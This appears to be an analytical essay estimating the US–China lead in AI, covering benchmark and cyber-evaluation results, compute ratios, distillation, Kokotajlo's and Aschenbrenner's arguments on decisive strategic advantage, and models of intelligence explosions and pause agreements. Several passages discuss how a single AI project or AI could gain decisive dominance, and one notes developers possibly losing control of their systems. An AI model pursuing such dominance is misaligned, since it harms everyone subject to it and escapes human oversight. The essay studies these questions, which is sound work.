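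The same two models scored 42% and 80% on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test. Measured in odds, Mythos Preview leads by a factor of 5.6 on PortBench and 2.8 on OTIS-AIME. The OTIS-AIME figure is close to worthless because the margin of error on the 99.5% score reaches 100%, where the odds become infinite.

A ceiling on scores doesn't explain every small gap. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the Chinese models' deficit on LiveBench had shrunk from about 15% earlier in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% in October. The best DeepSeek and Anthropic models both scored well below 100%, and their odds of success differed by a factor of only about 1.2, so the two were close on that test. But LiveBench consists of questions, puzzles and short tasks, and the Chinese models have done much worse on tasks that require a long sequence of actions.

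The clearest example comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 access to a simulated company network of about 20 computers and asked it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Measured in steps, the best American models got 1.7 times as far as Kimi K3. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

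The institutes also asked the models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3 never did, so that measure gives no finite ratio. It scored 32% overall on the test, which gives credit for partial progress. The number of cases of full control matters to someone who needs a working exploit, while the score with partial credit is a better guide to how soon Kimi's successors might produce one. Nobody defended the target in either test, and the simulated network contained a deliberate route in.

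### Multiples of time horizon

METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months. In January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. The multiples below come from the formula 2^(τ/d), not from measurements of any Chinese model.

| Time lead | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5x | 2x | 2.6x |
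| 7 months | 2x | 3.4x | 5.3x |

If an American model can handle eight-hour tasks, this conversion puts the limit for a rival four months behind at between 3 and 5.4 hours.

The fastest doubling time, 89 days, is also the least certain, because METR estimated it before a March 2026 correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, because too few of its tasks are that long. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least" 16 hours in the spring. Since the leader's horizon is now only a lower bound, so is its ratio to any follower's, and time horizons can no longer show whether the lead at the top is widening.

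### A tenfold lead in compute

The American lead of a few months looks far larger when measured in computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast essay that gathers other researchers' figures, puts the countrywide ratio of American to Chinese computing power at roughly 16 to 1 and the ratio for chip production at about 50 to 1. China narrows the gap in computing power by buying, smuggling and renting American chips.

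Other estimates give a smaller ratio. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 Nvidia H100 equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That is roughly a third of the country's total, which would therefore be about two million. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone has around five million, or a quarter of the world's supply, and that the five largest American cloud companies have over 70%. That would be about 14 million chips, or seven times China's total. The comparison is rough because the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, the figures may refer to different dates, and the American companies rent some of their chips to Chinese customers.

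The ratios between individual companies are at least as large. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Qian notes that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

A tenfold ratio in compute can amount to a lead of months because compute has been growing so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a company with a tenth of OpenAI's compute has what OpenAI had 20 months earlier.

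Algorithms also improve, which shortens the lag further. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that a leading developer's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, or doubles about every 3.2 months. At that rate, a tenfold lead is 3.3 doublings, or 10.5 months, and a sixteenfold lead is four doublings, or 12.6 months. This assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms on any given date and use the same share of their compute for training. The result is close to the 13 months that researchers would expect from computing power alone, according to 80,000 Hours.

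The essay puts the actual lag at about half that, or six and a half months, which at the same growth rate corresponds to a fourfold lead in effective compute. China's developers are therefore performing as though they had about four times as many chips as they do. The essay attributes this mainly to distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to millions of questions. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap and has the same effect as a fourfold increase in chips.

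The agreement between these numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, since the estimates may rest on similar growth rates. A simpler possible explanation for part of the missing factor is that national totals include chips that don't contribute to the best model. Epoch AI points out that the top laboratories don't use much of the world's AI compute. If a larger share of America's chips serves customers or belongs to companies outside the race, the ratio that matters for training is lower than 16.

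The pattern is similar for single training runs. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. CAISI judged that V4 Pro matched GPT-5, so DeepSeek reached about the same level eight months later. At the 2.8-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues assumed, ordinary algorithmic progress would have reduced the computation needed by only a factor of two over those eight months. The rest of the difference would have to come from DeepSeek's own efficiency, what it learned from the leaders, or an error in the GPT-5 estimate.

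### The leads that laboratories claim

Developers' own accounts of the gap are harder to rely on. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it no more than two months behind. But CAISI found that the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a test that Z.ai couldn't have trained on. Epoch AI sees open-weight models in general doing worse on private tests than on public ones, and suggests that their developers work harder at raising public scores.

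American companies, too, have an interest in how large the gap appears. In its 2026 paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic describes Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in model intelligence. It argues that a shortage of compute holds them back, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and distilling American models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Qian quotes, Amodei calls for democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. Neither "not far behind" nor "as large as possible" specifies a gap in months.

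David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead over China at "six to nine months", according to 80,000 Hours. That is near the upper end of the published estimates. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said China was "nanoseconds behind". Huang wants permission to sell more chips there, and has argued that export controls cost Nvidia its Chinese market.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

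All the public estimates compare models that outsiders can test. Leading companies sometimes withhold their best systems for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch AI warns that this may make it understate the gap. Its table lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score.

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. That delay of nearly four months is about as long as the measured lag between open and closed models. If a leader always held its best model back for that long, its true lead over the open models would be nearly eight months, unless the open models' developers were also holding models back.

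## Whether faster progress shortens the lead that is needed

A lead of four to eight months would have mattered little in earlier arms races. Even America's four-year head start with the atomic bomb may not have been decisive. But if AI speeds up technological progress, a month could bring as much change as a year or a decade does now, and a short lead might give as much advantage as a long one used to.

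The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo set out this argument in detail in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He was responding to people who thought that nobody would get far enough ahead to dominate, because AI would develop gradually and many competitors would buy and steal each other's ideas. They often cited Paul Christiano's description of the future as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo accepted that description but still put the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

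### From 30 years to a few months

The argument has four premises:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could have conquered the world.
2. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years to 0.3 years (about four months) should be enough.
3. Leads of that size are common in technology, and an AI project could plausibly have one.
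4. The project has a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for the few years that matter.

To support the first premise, Kokotajlo compared great powers with the world 30 years earlier. He thought that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state would have been at least a 10-to-1 favourite (400 points in Elo terms) against the entire world of three decades before. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and soon became obsolete themselves. In a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, the newer side would keep winning until it ran out of ammunition. He also thought that any great power of 1910 could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers hadn't stood in the way.

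The second premise simply divides 30 years by the speed-up.

Kokotajlo supports the fourth premise with a model, because critics objected that no single project could out-invent the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. Everyone can use the published ideas, so the project with the largest private hoard has access to the most ideas, even if its rivals together discover far more. If having more ideas makes new ones easier to find, that project's hoard grows faster than anyone else's.

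A project could lose its hoard through leaks and spying, or have to reveal it to earn money. Kokotajlo expected leaks at close to the present rate even if research ran 10 to 100 times faster, since the employees and spies would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but it had to guard a whole economy for decades, while an AI company would only have to guard itself for a few years. A project might also not need to earn money, since the AI company DeepMind had never made a profit and its parent company was covering losses of about a billion dollars a year.

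In his scenario, the leader starts a year ahead and its lead shrinks to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But if progress is 10 to 100 times faster, six months equals only five to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times faster for six months to equal 30 years, so a six-month lead would be enough only in the upper part of his range.

### Two cars and a strong wind

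In early 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew the fourth premise in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in clock time, which is how long the follower would need to gain access to as many ideas as the leader has now.

Suppose the leader has 100 more ideas than the follower and each gains about 100 ideas a year. The follower is one year behind. If both then speed up to 1,000 ideas a year, the follower can gain those 100 ideas in about five weeks. The leader hasn't lost any of its hoard, but most of its lead in time has gone. (The calendar lag, which looks backwards, falls a few weeks later.)

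Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating down a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Likewise, the leading project's time lead stays constant if both projects hoard their discoveries and each speeds up only through its own. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it's as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

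With the same invented numbers, a leader that gains 1,000 ideas a year, 90% of them public, adds 100 private ideas a year. If the follower finds 90 of its own in that year, the leader's advantage grows from 100 ideas to 110, a lead of just under six weeks. To restore its one-year lead, the leader would have to be 1,000 ideas ahead, which would take nine years even if the follower found none of its own.

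Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a speed-up would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the 20th century. He stood by his other premises, including that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive. When a commenter suggested that the essay's main claim still held, he answered that a decisive advantage was still possible, but that the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion. The more widely research is distributed, the harder it is for anyone to stay far ahead. He still thought that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

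### Counting the needed lead in ideas

Another commenter asked whether the ability to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas rather than in clock time. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky." He had no data showing that the number of years needed had fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year, but said that finding such data would be a great confirmation.

The 30-year conjecture already implies a fixed lead in ideas, if "ten times faster" means ten times as many ideas a year:

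| Ideas a year | Lead needed, in time | Lead needed, in ideas | Time value of a 100-idea lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 years | 3,000 | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 3 years | 3,000 | about 5 weeks |
| 10,000 | 0.3 years | 3,000 | under 4 days |

Faster progress shortens the needed lead and the actual lead by the same proportion, so a leader with 100 private ideas always has a thirtieth of the 3,000 it needs. It helps the leader only by letting it accumulate private ideas sooner. If a company makes 30% of all discoveries, none of them leak, and its rivals keep none of theirs private, it would need almost ten years to get 3,000 ideas ahead at ten times the old speed, and about one year at 100 times. Kokotajlo's claim about 30% therefore looks much more plausible at the higher speed, though the calculation leaves out the extra speed that the leader's own ideas would give it.

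"Ten times faster" could also mean ten times the percentage growth rate, which is closer to how people usually describe the Industrial Revolution. The conjecture then implies a fixed ratio, since a 30-year lead with a doubling time of 30 years and a three-year lead with a doubling time of three years are both twofold. A fixed ratio and a fixed gap give different results if a leader and a follower start with 200 and 100 ideas, share none of them, and each double their total every year. After four years they have 3,200 and 1,600. If dominance takes a gap of 1,000 ideas, the leader achieves it during the fourth year. If it takes four times as many ideas as the follower has, the leader never achieves it, because it always has twice as many.

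The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also describe the required lead as a gap in capability. They divide AI capability into numbered levels and doubt that being one level ahead of a rival is ever enough for dominance. Dominance may instead require being at level 30 when the rival is at level 15. That gap is a lead of 15 months if AI advances one level a month, but about six weeks if it advances ten levels a month. They accept that self-improving AI could open such a gap, but argue that developers would be more likely to lose control of their systems during such rapid progress, and then no country would have the advantage.

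### Countries and companies

Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo about major powers. In a reply quoted in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that one major power could pull ahead technologically and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and that this would tend to happen over shorter periods as progress accelerated. He didn't think a company could do the same.

Christiano objected that a company that refuses to sell its technology has less money to spend on computers and other people's inventions, so it falls behind companies that do sell. To have more computing power than all its rivals combined, the company would already need to account for a large share of the world's spending, and Christiano would then call it a coalition of states rather than a project.

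Kokotajlo replied that companies can run on investors' money for years. But he later accepted that this would be harder in a very fast-growing economy, where investors rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be relatively poor the next. Another participant pointed out that a company can avoid this problem by selling access to its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could tax the whole booming economy and spend the money on a secret project. That would work for a state, so it supports Christiano's distinction.

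In his review, Kokotajlo said that he had imagined a company taking over the American government from inside, by using its technology for lobbying and activism, and had never imagined it fighting the government. But his 30-year figure comes from wars between states, so it is weak evidence of how far ahead a company would have to be to take over this way.

The lead needed may also depend on the leader's size. A participant in the original discussion pointed out that the great powers were already a large part of the world, whereas an AI project with a budget of $1 billion a year was about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy. Such a project would have to double about 17 times to match the world economy, and one with $100 billion a year would still need ten doublings. Kokotajlo agreed that smaller countries would need longer leads. He thought the Estonia of 2020 could probably conquer the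 world of 1920, but was less sure about the world of 1970. If a small country needs a lead of 50 to 100 years, dividing by ten as before gives five to ten years instead of three.

### How good the historical evidence is

Kokotajlo's weapons examples convincingly show that a fleet or air force 30 years newer than its opponents would usually have won battles easily. But a conqueror also has to supply its forces and hold territory. In his most vivid example, he suggested that Germany as it was in 1939 would have been about a 10 to 1 favorite against the whole world of 1910, but Germany would have had trouble doing both.

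A commenter objected that this Germany would have arrived without the trading partners and supply network its forces depended on. It had begun the war without enough fuel and munitions in reserve to conquer western Europe. The industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied fuel and steel in the quantity or quality it needed, so its tanks would have won every battle until they ran out of petrol. Kokotajlo first answered that Germany could have seized western Europe's industry before its own economy collapsed, or rebuilt its economy within a year or two. After further argument, he called himself "just an armchair general" and conceded that the commenter might be right.

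The objection applies to other modern armies too. The commenter cited Martin van Creveld's *Supplying War*, a history of military logistics, to argue that earlier European armies could live off the land and use captured equipment, but that by the First World War guns and railways had become too specialised for that. More advanced forces may therefore depend more on industry that they don't have time to build during a short lead.

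The failed American war in Afghanistan is a better test than an imaginary war because the gap in technology was real and large. When the United States invaded in 2001, most of the serious weapons in the country dated from the Soviet war, which ended in 1989.

The premise that the needed lead shrinks in proportion to the speedup in progress has even less support. Kokotajlo argued that a 30-year lead probably wasn't decisive for most of human history but probably became decisive after the Industrial Revolution. If he is right, the needed lead fell as progress sped up. But a comparison of two eras can't show that a tenfold speedup cuts the needed lead by a factor of ten rather than two or three, and the argument extends the pattern to rates of progress at which no war has been fought.

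### What else has to speed up

It is reasonable to expect the needed lead to shrink in proportion to the speedup if power depends only on accumulated technological progress. Someone who does 30 years of weapons design in three years ends up with the same designs. The lead shrinks less if building the weapons, persuading allies or fighting the war takes as long as before. Suppose two years of an original 30-year lead were spent on building and fighting, which don't speed up. With research ten times faster, the needed lead is 2.8 years plus two, or 4.8 years instead of three. With research 100 times faster, it is about 2.3 years instead of 0.3.

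Research is unlikely to speed up evenly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably bring a century of technological development in less than ten years, but that progress will be faster in mathematics and computer science than in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. A six-month lead could then amount to many years of progress in software but much less in fields that require long physical trials.

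Slow institutions can also help the leader. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that human and institutional responses to AI may not speed up along with the technology, and a rival government's decision to arm itself or form an alliance is one such response. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review argued similarly that if spying depends on human relationships, it will fall behind research, and hoarding will become easier. Kokotajlo agreed that this would make a decisive advantage more likely than in past periods of rapid change, but he wasn't sure that it would outweigh the automatic shortening of leads.

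Writers on current policy make opposite assumptions about how quickly armed forces can adopt AI. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter restrictions on them, claims that a government could field new AI capabilities for targeting or drone swarms "in weeks, not years". It thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous", though it rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces need years to absorb AI. If they continue to need years, faster progress in AI models will do little to shorten the lead needed.

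### The Gulf War as a model

Leopold Aschenbrenner drew a similar inference from the 1991 Gulf War in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years, mainly in guided weapons, sensors and early stealth aircraft. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks.

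He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual speed, 20 to 30 years of progress would take two to three years, so he thinks a lead of "a year or two or three" could be as decisive as the coalition's was. He acknowledges that unknown scientific limits and practical frictions could slow this progress, but thinks no "godlike" advances are necessary. He also expects robots to automate factories, so his argument doesn't assume that only research speeds up.

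The Gulf War shows that a lead of this size can be overwhelming on a battlefield, even against a large army. It is weaker evidence about world domination. The United States was far larger and richer than Iraq, and the coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war and stopped fighting without taking over the country. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could find and disable an opponent's nuclear forces, but the war provides no evidence for that.

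Aschenbrenner's suggestion that "mere months" might be decisive needs a further assumption. If a decade brings a century's worth of progress, six months brings only five years' worth, far less than the coalition's lead. He argues that during a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly build better ones, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from something much more capable. The first of these more capable systems might be enough to give a decisive advantage by themselves, perhaps by hacking an opponent's military. That argument relies on a sudden jump in AI capability, so the Gulf War comparison can't support it.

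### How many years could fit into one

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) give the most careful estimate of such a jump. They model an AI company that replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's stock of chips stays fixed, so all further progress comes from better software.

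The first uncertainty in the model is how much faster software improves once the AI researchers start work. Davidson and Houlden use a range of two to 32 times, with a median of eight. The second is whether progress then accelerates or slows down. This depends on r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. Because better software provides more AI labour for research, progress accelerates if r is above 1. Their median for r is 1.2, but their range is 0.4 to 3.6, so they can't rule out an immediate slowdown.

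On these assumptions, they estimate a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in under a year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require a radically new approach to AI. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. Holding chips constant makes the estimates more cautious, but the model also leaves out any pauses to check whether the new systems are safe.

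Davidson and Houlden assume that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. A developer one year behind therefore normally has a tenth of the leader's effective compute. If the leader makes three years' worth of progress in the year before the follower automates its own research, the leader will have 1,000 times the follower's effective compute.

Software can't keep improving indefinitely, because no program could make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the automated researchers takes 10²⁸ operations, compared with about 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore allow a 10,000-fold improvement, and they expect further gains from better data and learning methods. They estimate the total possible improvement at between a million-fold and 10¹⁶-fold, equivalent to six to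 16 years of progress at recent rates. As software approaches the limit, the returns to software research, r, fall to zero and progress stops.

The next table uses the lowest limit, a million-fold improvement, and an invented path towards it. Both developers have the same number of chips, and the follower repeats the leader's progress exactly one year later.

| Years since the leader automated research | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Ratio | Absolute gap |
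|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 99,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 900,000 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |

The ratio peaks after one year and the absolute gap after three. By the fourth year the follower has caught up, and only having more chips could still give either side an advantage. A higher limit would allow a larger and longer lead, but a software advantage alone would still be temporary unless the leader used it to stop the follower.

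These are years of AI progress, whereas Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner count years of progress in weapons and industry, and nobody has established how to convert one into the other. Davidson and Houlden suggest that a million-fold increase in effective compute might turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts into 30 million far more capable ones, thinking four times as fast. Six years of AI progress might be worth more than 30 years of military progress if these researchers could invent and test weapons quickly, but much less if they had to wait for factories and field trials.

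## What makes a lead in months grow or shrink

The examples so far have mostly fixed the follower's delay in advance, but the delay can change even if neither side changes its plans. A simple law for the speed of research shows why. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a version of it to study how rival countries might agree to pause AI development:

speed of progress = research productivity × research capacity.

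Research productivity is how much a given amount of research achieves. It depends on the developer's current capability, because better models help more with research. Research capacity depends on the computing power the developer puts into research. Gan, an economist, assumes diminishing returns, so that a developer needs four times the computing power to double its research capacity.

### Races without copying

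Suppose two developers learn nothing from each other and have the same, unchanging research capacity. Each developer's speed then depends only on its capability, so the follower passes through each level as fast as the leader did. A six-month lead therefore stays six months however fast progress becomes. Davidson and Houlden's model of a software intelligence explosion works this way because it holds computing power constant.

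If both sides keep buying chips, their capacity grows with the calendar and the lead shrinks. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and the two sides have equal research capacity that doubles every year. If each side now does one unit of research a month, the leader was doing 0.71 units a month half a year ago, and it has done about 5.1 units since then. The follower still has to do those 5.1 units. In a year's time, each side will be doing two units a month. The leader will still be 5.1 units ahead, but it will have done its latest 5.1 units in only 2.7 months, so its time lead will be 2.7 months. After t months, the lead is

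τ(t) = −12 × log₂[1 − (1 − 2^(−6/12)) × 2^(−t/12)].

After two years, the lead is 1.3 months. These figures are calculated from the model and are not a forecast, but they show that a lead can shrink by more than half in a year without either side gaining an advantage in resources. The capability ratio also stays the same if research productivity is proportional to capability.

A lead in months can grow if the leader has more research capacity than the follower. The next table shows the same arithmetic for leaders with different amounts of compute. As in Gan's model, each side's compute doubles every six months, so its research capacity doubles every year.

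| Leader's compute, relative to the follower's | Lead now | After one year | After two years | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6 months | 2.7 months | 1.3 months | 0 |
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4 times | 6 months | 8.7 months | 10.3 months | 12 months |
| 10 times | 6 months | 11.6 months | 15.3 months | 20 months |

The leader needs twice the follower's compute just to stay six months ahead. With more than that, its lead grows towards a limit, the time the follower's compute takes to reach the leader's present amount. For a tenfold advantage the limit is 20 months, the same figure as from converting OpenAI's compute into months. The lead can grow without limit only if the leader's compute keeps growing faster than the follower's.

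Real leads are shorter than these limits. In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, estimates that the United States has about five times China's compute but leads by only three to six months, and expects that lead to stay the same size. By the arithmetic above, a fivefold advantage should produce a lead of about 14 months. The forecasters argue that the lead depends on how much compute a single project has, and both countries divide theirs among many companies. They estimate that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. China could therefore catch up by giving one project a larger share of its chips. But on those figures OpenAI still has at least five times DeepSeek's compute, so the division of chips can't explain why DeepSeek is so close now, and copying is a better explanation.

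It also isn't clear which kind of race automated research would produce. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, find mixed evidence on whether computing power would limit a software explosion. Developers test new ideas by running experiments, and if those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't sustain an explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes two further obstacles when compute is fixed. If AI systems only become more efficient at the research tasks they already do, the tasks that still need humans eventually limit overall progress. If they only learn to do more of the tasks, the same chips have to cover more work. A leader whose software progress stalled for any of these reasons would depend on buying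 more chips, and its lead in months would shrink unless it had a large enough compute advantage.

### A follower that learns from the leader

Gan's model adds diffusion to the progress law. It measures capability on an index that starts at 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and ends at 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The capability gap, G, is the absolute gap on this index, and the calendar lag is what we call the time lead. The catch-up time, T*, is how long the leader could stop completely before the follower caught up.

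In its simplest form, the model gives the follower's speed as

a + δG,

where a is the progress from its own research, in index points per month, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. (In the full model, a isn't constant but grows with the follower's compute and capability.) If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, the follower needs

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ months, with u = δG₀ / a.

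Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If u is 4, the follower is getting four-fifths of its progress from the leader.

Catching up takes longer than the lead in months suggests because the follower has less left to copy as the gap narrows. Suppose the gap is 100 units and the follower covers 16.7 units a month, about 13.3 from diffusion (copying the leader) and 3.4 from its own research. At that speed, it would close the gap in six months. But after six months it has covered only 69 units and slowed to 7.5 units a month, so the last 31 units take another six months.

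Two followers can be equally far behind on every test and have very different catch-up times. In the full model, which also starts with a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress and closes 10.6% of the gap each month. A follower with the same six-month lag, as much compute as the leader and no diffusion would have a catch-up time of only 4.4 months. It has to repeat the leader's last six months of research, but it starts with 1.41 times the capacity the leader had six months ago, and its capacity keeps growing.

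A leader that merely slows down can stay ahead as long as it progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's calibration, the leader uses half its compute for capability research at full speed, but would need to use only about 0.86% to avoid ever being overtaken. However, the follower would almost catch up, leaving the leader with a lead too short to respond to anything.

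The leader can also hold the follower back. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Gan doesn't estimate the cost or feasibility of either.

### A pause that leaves the gap unchanged

Gan's most useful result for measuring leads is that the longer both countries have paused, the faster the follower catches up if it secretly restarts its research. While both comply, neither gains any capability, so the gap on the index stays the same. But both keep installing chips, and a follower that restarts can use all the compute that has accumulated since the pause began.

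The table shows how long a follower would need to reach the leader's frozen level, depending on when it broke the agreement. All five followers start six months behind. The first column gives the share of the leader's compute that would produce research as strong as the follower's own.

| Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's compute | Share of its initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start | After one year | After two years |
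|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2% | 81% | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| About 7% | 61% | 9.1 months | 5.9 months | 3.6 months |
| About 18% | 41% | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 50% | None | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 100% | None | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

For the follower in the top row, which is Gan's main case, the catch-up time falls by more than half in two years, although the capability gap hasn't changed. The calendar lag rises. The leader was at the follower's level six months before the pause, so after a year of pausing the lag is 18 months. The leader has lost over three months of the time it would have to respond, but an observer who relied on the calendar lag would think it had become three times as safe.

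Inspectors have to detect a follower's secret programme early enough for the leader to restart its own before the follower catches up. In the main case, a ten-month response is fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

The decline hardly depends on how fast AI would progress without a pause. When Gan doubles the length of an unrestrained takeoff from 18 months to 36, the catch-up time after two years rises from 5.7 months to 5.8. But the decline depends on compute growing throughout the pause, so an agreement that also limited new chips would slow or stop it. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that unused compute, which it compares to "dry tinder", could lead to a very fast takeoff if an agreement collapsed.

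### Where the numbers come from

Gan calls the inputs illustrative. The six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the 18-month takeoff are targets based on AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American regulation from August 2026. It says the American lead over China "seems like" four to eight months, and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It says catching up would take longer than the lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

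The four-to-eight-month figure agrees with the measurements from 2026. The one-year figure is a judgment that the proposals don't support with a calculation. The 81% share for diffusion isn't a measurement either, because Gan chose the model's parameters to reproduce the one-year figure. With a 12-month catch-up time, the simple formula implies that diffusion provides 94% of the follower's progress if the lead is four months, but only 58% if it is eight.

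The one-year catch-up time also looks somewhat long given estimates of Chinese compute. In Gan's main case, the follower's own research is only as strong as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute. The AI Futures Project itself gives China about a fifth of America's compute, and most of the other estimates are between a fifteenth and a seventh. If Chinese developers used their chips about as well as American developers do, they would be closer to the second and third rows of the table, with an initial catch-up time of roughly seven to nine months. A year could still be right if they use their chips much less effectively or have to use more of them to serve customers.

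AI Futures Project argues that American companies could have a larger lead at superhuman AI if they slowed down and spent the time on security than if they raced. They are far from being able to stop a determined state from stealing their models, so if they raced, China might have superhuman AI almost immediately after they did. Gan's main case leaves this effect out because the model holds the rate of diffusion fixed. The argument is plausible if security does improve during the delay, but if security stays as poor as it is, slowing down would only shrink the lead.

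### When a breakout would be decisive

The progress law describes capability, not power, so Gan has to make an assumption about when a secret advance succeeds. In the main case, Gan assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower passes the leader's frozen level.

This is a strong assumption, and the model shows how much depends on it. Suppose the follower breaks a 36-month pause on the first day, and the leader doesn't respond until the pause ends. The follower overtakes the leader after 12 months, but then it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed at the same capability and date. After the pause, the leader restarts and still reaches the top of the index first, in month 39.6. The follower's breakout therefore fails if the goal is to be first to AI that surpasses human scientists, and it succeeds only if the follower can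 do something decisive with its temporary lead.

The main assumption doesn't work at all for two countries with equal capability, because either would pass the other as soon as it cheated. For them, Gan assumes instead that a breakout is decisive once the cheater has opened up a lead of Δ months, meaning as much progress as an unrestrained developer makes in the first Δ months of the takeoff. If the cheating begins d months into the pause, this takes

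(1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)] months,

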